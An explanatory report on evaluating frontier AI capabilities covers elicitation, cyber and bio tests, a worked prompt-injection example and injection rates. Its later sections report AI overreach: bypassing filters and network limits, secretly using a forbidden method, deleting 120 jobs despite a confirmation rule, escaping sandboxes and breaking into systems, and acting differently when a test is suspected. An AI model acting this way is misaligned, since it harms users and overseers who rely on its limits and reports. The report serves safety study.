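Evaluators call this search "elicitation". Its guiding principle is that a low score is evidence of safety only if the tester seriously tried to get a high one. The principle grew out of earlier work on improving models after training. By 2023, researchers could raise a finished model's scores by changing the prompt or by running the code it wrote, as in Program of Thoughts, for far less than the cost of training a new model. A safety test can therefore go out of date if someone builds a better harness for the model, even if nobody retrains it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025, according to its *Science of Evaluations*.

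Much of the work in estimating dangerous capability is checking that the test ran properly. A model with a broken terminal scores zero, the same as a model without the skill, and in a risk test that zero makes the model look safe rather than weak, as it would on an ordinary benchmark. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test transcripts that found refusals and faults in tool use.

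In its biological tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ran several training snapshots and a version without safeguards against harmful requests, then reported the highest score on each test. This biases the result upwards, which is reasonable for a risk estimate. If five snapshots were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the highest would be about 2.3 points too high on average.

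Repeated attempts matter too. Someone who can tell when an attempt has worked needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If attempts were independent, a model with a 5% success rate would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The real chance is lower because a model tends to fail in the same way each time. Still, a 5% success rate is not very reassuring for a cyberattack that a computer can retry all night, though it is more reassuring for laboratory work, where one attempt can take weeks.

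### Biological tests

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having reached only the lower threshold.

These are four of the tests behind that judgment. A GPU is a chip suited to machine learning.

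| Test | Tools and limits | Opus 5's result | Level that Anthropic considers notable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Model works as an agent | 0.802 and 0.872 | 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | None mentioned | 0.59 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | Code, a GPU, two hours of tool calls, one million tokens | Above the 75th percentile of 57 specialists | The 75th percentile |
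| Predicting whether virus shells assemble | Code, a GPU, 24 hours of tool calls, two million tokens, no internet | Better than a standard protein model | Beating that model |

On the first virology task, Opus 5 scored 0.002 above the threshold, so it could have scored below it with a slightly worse harness.

Anthropic doesn't report what Opus 5 would score on these tests without tools. Those scores aren't needed to estimate how capable the model could be, but comparing them with the scores with tools would help in choosing safeguards. If a dangerous ability depended mostly on one specialised program, restricting access to that program might remove much of the danger.

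The virus-shell test comes closest to such a comparison. It uses unpublished variants of a harmless virus that carries gene therapies. The model had to rely on its own knowledge and reasoning in one condition, also had a ready-made protein model in another, and had data to train one in a third. Opus 5 beat the standard protein model even in the first condition, so withholding that specialised tool would not have brought it below the notable level. But Anthropic lists the same computing allowance for every condition, so the first one doesn't show what the model can do without code.

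On the RNA test, Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Claude Mythos 5 under the limits in the table. When Anthropic raised the limits to 24 hours of tool calls and two million tokens, and gave each model eight graded reports from earlier attempts, Opus 5 came slightly behind on every measure but one.

Anthropic saw a wider gap when it asked the models to plan a 24-hour protein-design project with a budget of $10,000. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. One run of Opus 5 gave up on part of the goal and delivered 17 unranked designs, and the other delivered nothing. Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work. Anthropic cites this as a reason to place Opus 5 below Mythos 5 in risk. Three runs are thin evidence, though, and a user might be able to fix the problem with a harness that enforces deadlines.

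### Cyber tests and token budgets

A model cannot break into software without running programs, so cyber tests rarely have a meaningful no-tools condition. Testers vary the harness or the budget instead.

ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. A model can earn up to 16 flags per attempt, for steps that range from crashing the program to taking full control of it. Anthropic gave each model 300 turns, with five attempts per flaw in each of two conditions. In one condition the model could stop at any point, and in the other the harness prompted it to keep trying if it stopped early.

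The reminder raised Opus 5's average from 9.62 flags to 10.14, which is a small change compared with the difference between models. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56 with the reminder. Across both conditions, Opus 5 took full control in 99 of 410 attempts, Mythos 5 in 132 and Opus 4.8 in two. Anthropic lengthened the time limit from five hours to 12 and turned its safeguards off, but it used the benchmark's own harness. A skilled attacker might build a better one, so the models could probably score higher.

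The token budget can matter much more than a reminder. AISI and the security company Irregular gave models 10 to 50 times the usual budgets on private cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rates rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the 50-million-token budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which many attackers could afford.

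AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5 percentage points each time the tokens double. If a threshold were set at 20%, whether the model crossed it would depend on how many tokens the tester allowed.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends the work to other tests and newer models. No model completed one exercise, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated the longest cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans. For the best models, the estimate rose from roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

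Progress also appears faster with the larger budget. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper. At that rate, a measure that had been doubling every 4.8 months would double every three. But extra tokens didn't help on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks more computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see if it works.

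### AI research and METR's November update

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses a similar measure called the time horizon. This is usually the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time an expert would need. The model has tools in every test, so its time horizon always measures performance with tools.

The choice between good harnesses may not matter much here. According to METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the developers' own coding harnesses did no better than METR's defaults for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. One of those defaults is little more than the basic loop of tool calls and results. The token budget may matter more. Across 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI found that tasks that take people longer also need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. But AISI also notes that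 METR's results suggest very large budgets may not keep helping on all software tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, includes much longer tasks than before and more open-ended ones. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

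One difficulty is that testers run out of hard tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) explained that METR's previous task set was nearly too easy for the best models. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The set had few very long tasks, and METR often had to guess how long a person would need for them.

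Those human times add further uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative method. But an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 hours or 92. That is a serious problem for a threshold, which depends on how capable a model is now, not on how quickly models improve.

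Work that requires judgment is even harder to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, the staff rated designs from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while they rated those from models a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

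Anthropic has had similar trouble with its own research tests. It used to treat failure on a set of research tasks as evidence that a model couldn't speed up AI research dangerously. Opus 5 passes the top human mark on all but two of them. On one task it made a program 449 times faster, and Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of human work. Success on these tasks doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, so the tests can no longer show whether it is.

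Anthropic now relies mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model and on internal measures of research speed. It concluded that Opus 5 was not close to replacing its senior researchers and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. More recent evidence is closer to a doubling. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a November estimate by METR that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and perhaps by as much as three times. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.2 doesn't cross the threshold for automated research.

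METR is also testing how much newer models help people. Its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. The pilot covered a single task with a clear measure of success, which is the kind of work that suits models best.

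High scores can also overstate what a model does in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

### What happened when novices used models in a laboratory

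The gap between test scores and practice may be even wider when the work is physical. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on producing a virus, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

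All participants in the trial could use the web, and about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The trial therefore measured what a model adds for someone who already has a search engine and YouTube.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three of the trial's core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

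The trial produced only nine successes, too few to reveal a moderate effect, so this result doesn't show that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. If models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The 95% confidence interval for the change in success rate runs from a reduction of about three quarters to a 2.6-fold increase.

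Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that models increased success by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

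The models did well on written biology tests but helped participants less than those results might suggest. One possible reason is that they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials on the DNA assembly task, which a novice may not notice. Four in ten people also never uploaded a picture of their work, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

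Those models are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, or applying it to models with extra tools such as software that automates laboratory work. Better tools might prevent some of the failures. A model that can run sequence-analysis software could check an answer before giving it to a novice, though such software would help less with the novice's poor manual technique. Measuring the effect of tools would take a trial with at least three groups: one with the web, one with the web and a model, and one with a model that also has the tools. It would also need many more people, or easier tasks.

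In a more recent exercise, Anthropic had teams of experts, instead of novices, use Mythos 5.2 on two scientific planning problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. On the virus problem, 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model.

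Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 still cited papers of little relevance and overrated small changes to existing work. Mowshowitz agrees that the model doesn't reach the higher biological threshold, but he doubts that such exercises will catch a sudden jump in ability before it happens. The teams also had trouble with the product and its tools, so the same model might do better in a better harness.

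## What can go wrong when a model acts through tools?

A person can ignore a model's wrong answer, but a wrong action may do damage before anyone sees it. A biologist can recheck the gel if a model misjudges a protein's weight, but once a model books a flight with the wrong credit card, the money has been spent. Kapoor and colleagues found agents charging the wrong card in tests of airline customer service. They had to analyse the activity logs to find this, because benchmarks rarely detect or penalise such actions. A pass-or-fail score gives zero both to an agent that books nothing and to one that charges the wrong card.

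Tools can therefore raise a model's score while lowering the average value of its runs. Suppose a completed task is worth £10 and tools raise the success rate from 60% to 90%, but 1% of runs with tools each do £500 of damage. The average value of a run falls from £6 to £4. In this example, tools are worth having only if fewer than 0.6% of runs do damage.

A model acting through tools can do damage because an outsider has planted instructions in something it reads, because a user wants to do harm, or because it oversteps its limits to finish a legitimate task.

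### From a planted sentence to an action

Prompt injection exploits the fact that a model receives instructions and information in the same form, as text. Suppose a user asks a model to find a recipe for lentil soup and put the ingredients in an online shopping basket:

1. The model calls a tool that fetches a recipe page. The harness adds the page to the text so far.
2. Between two of the cooking steps, the page's owner has written that AI assistants must also add twelve jars of mustard.
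3. The model reads the user's request and the planted sentence together. Developers train models not to obey instructions in tool results, but training only makes obedience less likely.
4. If the model follows the planted sentence, it writes a tool call that adds the mustard. The call is correctly formed, so the harness carries it out.
5. The model tells the user that the basket is ready.

The page's owner never needed access to the model or the harness, because the instruction arrived in a tool result.

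An attacker can hide instructions in text that a model reads through its tools. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to send recent internal messages to an outsider. The danger is greatest when a model can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. Instructions planted on a public page can affect any agent that opens it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim.

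### How often does prompt injection work?

Testers plant instructions in material that the model will read, then count how often it carries out the unwanted action. A fixed list of known attacks is a weak test because a model may resist all of them and still follow a new one. Anthropic's main tests use attackers that adapt. For coding and operating a computer through its screen, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan gets 200 attempts at each scenario. The browsing test uses injections from professional attackers, with ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios.

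Anthropic also tests two safeguards. Probes inspect each tool result for planted instructions before the model acts on it. Auto mode combines these probes with a classifier, a program that here blocks tool calls it judges dangerous. These are the percentages of attempts that succeeded in July 2026, without safeguards and with them, when the models could think:

| Model | Coding, with probes | Computer use, with probes | Browser, with auto mode |
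|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56 → 0.18 | 0.54 → 0.25 | 3.70 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03 → 2.09 | 7.14 → 5.11 | 31.5 → 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 → 0.09 | 2.25 → 1.46 | 0.93 → 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.82 → 0.46 | 29.7 → 0 |

Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded about a tenth as often as attacks on Opus 4.8. But a model that resists attacks in one setting can be vulnerable in another. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on one of Gray Swan's injection benchmarks. A month later, nearly 30% of the browser attacks succeeded against it when it had no safeguards.

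All of the successful computer-use attacks on Opus 5 came from one of the 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 200 attempts in that scenario succeeded, or 7.5%, so an attacker who found it would do far better than the 0.54% average across all scenarios.

No attack on auto mode succeeded in 129 scenarios, but at the usual 95% confidence level, attacks could still work in as many as 2.3% of similar scenarios. Auto mode is stronger than probes alone because an attack has to get past one check on what the model reads and another on what it does. If each check independently missed 10% of attacks, only 1% would get past both. The benefit is smaller if the same wording tends to fool both checks.

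These tests could overstate or understate the danger. Real attackers seldom get 200 attempts at a scenario they have studied, and repeated attempts make them easier to catch. But the coding attacker had trained against earlier models, so one trained against Opus 5 might succeed more often.

Gray Swan built a separate benchmark for comparing companies' models, working with the UK and US government testing institutes and several developers, including Anthropic. It uses 1,130 attacks from a public competition, chosen because they worked on several models. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the success rates were 2.0% and 20.0%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, Sol's rate would have reached 38%, so some scenarios are probably much easier to attack than others. Anthropic ran its own models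 without extra safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have had some.

Resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly. In February 2026, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a computer-use test succeeded 17.8% of the time, VentureBeat reported. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one had worked was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Models newer than Opus 5 are now out, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes a further improvement in resisting injection.

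### Do models refuse less when they have tools?

Harmful requests in a conversation are usually for text, but a model with tools may also carry out a harmful action through a series of ordinary steps. For example, it can build a file on a private person with a few searches, some page reads and a saved document. None of these calls looks harmful by itself, so the model has to recognise the purpose of the whole task.

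Anthropic tests refusals both in conversation and with tools. These are the percentages of harmful requests that the models handled safely:

| Test | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections, single request | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Elections, longer conversation | 91 | 90 | 93 | 91 |
| Cyber misuse, coding tools | 89.0 | 89.4 | 90.3 | 92.4 |
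| Mixed misuse, computer-use tools | 93.8 | 81.7 | 85.7 | 84.7 |

All four models refused less often with tools than when they received a single request about elections, but the tests also cover different subjects. The coding test includes requests for malware and covert monitoring software, while the computer-use test covers surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. The longer election conversations involved no tools, yet the models handled only 90% to 93% of them appropriately, because simulated users gradually escalated their requests. Much of the apparent effect of tools could therefore come from the subject or the length of the exchange. A fair test would give each model the same harmful request with and without tools.

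The average refusal rate also doesn't show how much a user could gain by repeating a request. Anthropic ran each of the 61 malicious coding requests ten times, and Opus 5 failed to refuse in about 67 of the 610 runs. If every request had the same 11% chance of getting through on each try, a user would succeed at least once in five tries 44% of the time. If instead about seven requests nearly always got through and the rest never did, trying again would hardly help.

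Refusing more often can make a model less useful to people with good reasons to ask. Sonnet 5 had the highest refusal rate on malicious coding requests, but it completed only 91.6% of permitted requests, such as testing a website for weaknesses, compared with 99.8% for Opus 5. An attacker and a hired security tester may ask for the same scan, and the model usually can't check who has permission. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* lists accepting claims of authorisation that the model can't verify as one of Mythos 5.1's relative weaknesses.

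Anthropic also measures what a model could do if it didn't refuse. Testers told a version of Opus 5 with reduced safety training to run a political influence campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media platforms. It could create accounts, post and track results, and the simulation responded with bans and posting limits. The model scored 23.5 out of 32 on one scenario and 26 on the other. Anthropic judged that a real campaign would still need substantial human direction. The fully trained version refused both tasks, so safety training prevented misuse that the model could at least partly carry out.

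### Going too far to finish a task

A model can overreach without an attacker or a harmful request. Developers train models to complete tasks, and a model that meets an obstacle has to work out whether it is a fault to fix or a limit that someone set on purpose. If a website won't load, for example, the site may be down or someone may have blocked access to it.

Anthropic used automated review to monitor its staff's use of Opus 5 and some test runs. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions, the model tried to bypass a safety filter or a network restriction. More rarely, it tried to gain access to a service illegitimately. In one case, an early version had accidentally lost its login and tried to get back in without permission. In every attempt, the model was trying to finish the user's task, and the review found no sabotage and no attempts to escape oversight.

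Some cases look more deliberate than a misunderstanding. A near-final version of Opus 5 read a website by a method that its instructions ruled out. In its thinking, the model cited the rule and argued that it couldn't apply in this case. It then used the method without telling the user. Anthropic later examined the case with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. The output included "deceptive" and "dishonest", as well as speculation about how a grader would view the action, although this wasn't a training run.

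In one of Anthropic's behavioural tests, the harness gave Opus 5 a reminder that deleting data required the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn, and that earlier approvals didn't carry over. The user had previously asked it to "clean up the batch". The model quoted the reminder in its thinking, concluded that the earlier request was enough authorisation, and deleted 120 jobs.

Most overreach is milder. Anthropic reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes and found that the model often added unrequested fixes, tests and files. In one episode, a user asked only how a feature worked. The model found a bug while preparing its answer and fixed it without asking, though it told the user and offered to undo the change. Across roughly 3,200 behavioural test sessions, Opus 5 ignored explicit limits about as often as Opus 4.8 and slightly more often than Mythos 5, but it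 took fewer reckless actions that were hard to reverse.

Rates are much higher when testers provoke the behaviour. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its isolated test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment, where the tasks were impossible to solve without escaping. This result shows what the model may do under pressure, while the 0.01% figure describes its everyday work.

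### Why OpenAI paused its strongest models

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to keep working on difficult problems for a long time. That persistence also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. A small group of staff using the model saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to build new tests and safeguards.

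Another incident became public in July. During internal cybersecurity tests, models running with reduced safeguards escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, the dataset-sharing site. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Mills reports that hundreds of agents coordinated the work to do better on the test. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to systems during testing, after testers accidentally left them connected to the internet, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

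On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run for search tasks reached the public internet and used a public chatbot. The agent should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had assumed in its safety case, the argument for why the run was safe, that the model couldn't reach the live internet.

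OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and checked for other gaps by attacking the system. The pause ended on 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes keeping models in isolated environments during research and monitoring them closely when its staff use them.

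### What do safeguards cost?

A limit is most dependable when the harness enforces it. Telling a model not to delete files makes deletion less likely, but a model with no means of deleting files can't do it at all, even when the user wants it to.

**Read-only tools** let a model look things up without changing anything. They should keep much of the gain on exam questions, because searching for a fact or cropping an image needs no lasting change. Tasks such as rebuilding an industrial part require the model to write and run programs, but it can do that in a disposable container without affecting anything outside it. The restriction limits everyday work far more, since a read-only agent can't send an email or book a flight. Such an agent still isn't completely safe, because planted text can distort its answer and a request to an outside website can reveal private information.

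**Restricted networks** block some or all of the web. They don't affect a calculator, but they could remove most of the benefit of search on questions that depend on published facts. A stored copy of the web preserves part of that benefit, although it lacks anything published after the copy was made.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that stronger isolation caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company had already paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In mid-August, a significant number of training and testing jobs for its Astra models were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

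**Human approval** can stop a harmful action before it happens, but it uses up the time that an agent is meant to save. At ten seconds per call, approving the 600 tool calls that o3 once made on a single problem would take 100 minutes. Someone who has approved 500 harmless calls may also not read the next one carefully. It makes more sense to require approval only for payments, deletions, messages and other actions that are hard to undo. The harness should block these actions until the person agrees, because a model can find reasons to ignore a written approval rule, as the 120 deleted jobs show.

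A classifier can replace some of these approvals, as in Anthropic's auto mode, but it will sometimes block legitimate work, which wastes time and can lead the model to overreach. During Anthropic's monitoring, a filter wrongly rejected a code change, and an early version of Opus 5 looked for a way past the filter.

Activity logs let a model keep all its tools. Their main drawback is the computing power needed to review them. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. If the total computing power is fixed, the model would then have about a sixth less for its own work. In the UK AI Security Institute's example of a cyber task, the score rises by 5 percentage points with each doubling of tokens. At that rate, the monitoring would lower the score by only about 1.3 points.

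However, reviewing logs is too slow to prevent a quick mistake. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. Once they decide to stop a job, the system described in OpenAI's *Control Room* halts the model's output within 35 seconds. An agent that makes one tool call every ten seconds could make 360 calls during the hour before that decision.

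Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has extended monitoring to all internal uses of its models with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The incident showed that isolation alone couldn't contain highly capable models. Using both makes sense despite the cost, because isolation can limit the damage before anyone reads the logs, and the logs can show when isolation has failed.

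### How reassuring is one in 10,000?

A rate below 0.01% is reassuring for a single action. Most people who use a model for a short task will never see it try to get around a restriction. Some attempts also fail. One of Opus 5's failed because the weakness it looked for didn't exist in that system.

The same rate is more worrying for long tasks and heavy use. If each pass through the tool loop counts as one completion, and passes are independent with a constant rate of 0.01%, a task with 200 passes would have about a 2% chance of at least one attempt. A billion completions would produce 100,000 attempts. Mills, citing unnamed sources, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September. Most were not known to have caused real harm, and some came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. But OpenAI's agents had also caused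 real harm by leaking 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breaching an Australian government website.

The true rate may also be higher than the reported rate, because monitoring counts only the attempts it detects. If Anthropic's reviewer caught half of the attempts, the true rate would be twice the reported rate.

A low rate in staged tests is even weaker evidence if models behave better when they recognise a test. Opus 5 mentioned suspecting a test less often than Anthropic's other recent models did, and Anthropic doesn't know why. Its analysis of the model's internal activity found cases in which the model seemed to be taking a grader into account without mentioning one, so the model's silence is little evidence that it didn't suspect a test. This is less of a problem for Anthropic's monitoring figure, which comes largely from real work. But Anthropic's staff may give the model different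 tasks than the public does, and they are unlikely to be trying to misuse it.

A rate also counts every incident equally. If one completion in 10,000 causes an incident, incidents that cost £50 each to fix add half a penny to the average cost of a completion, while incidents that cost £5 million each add £500.
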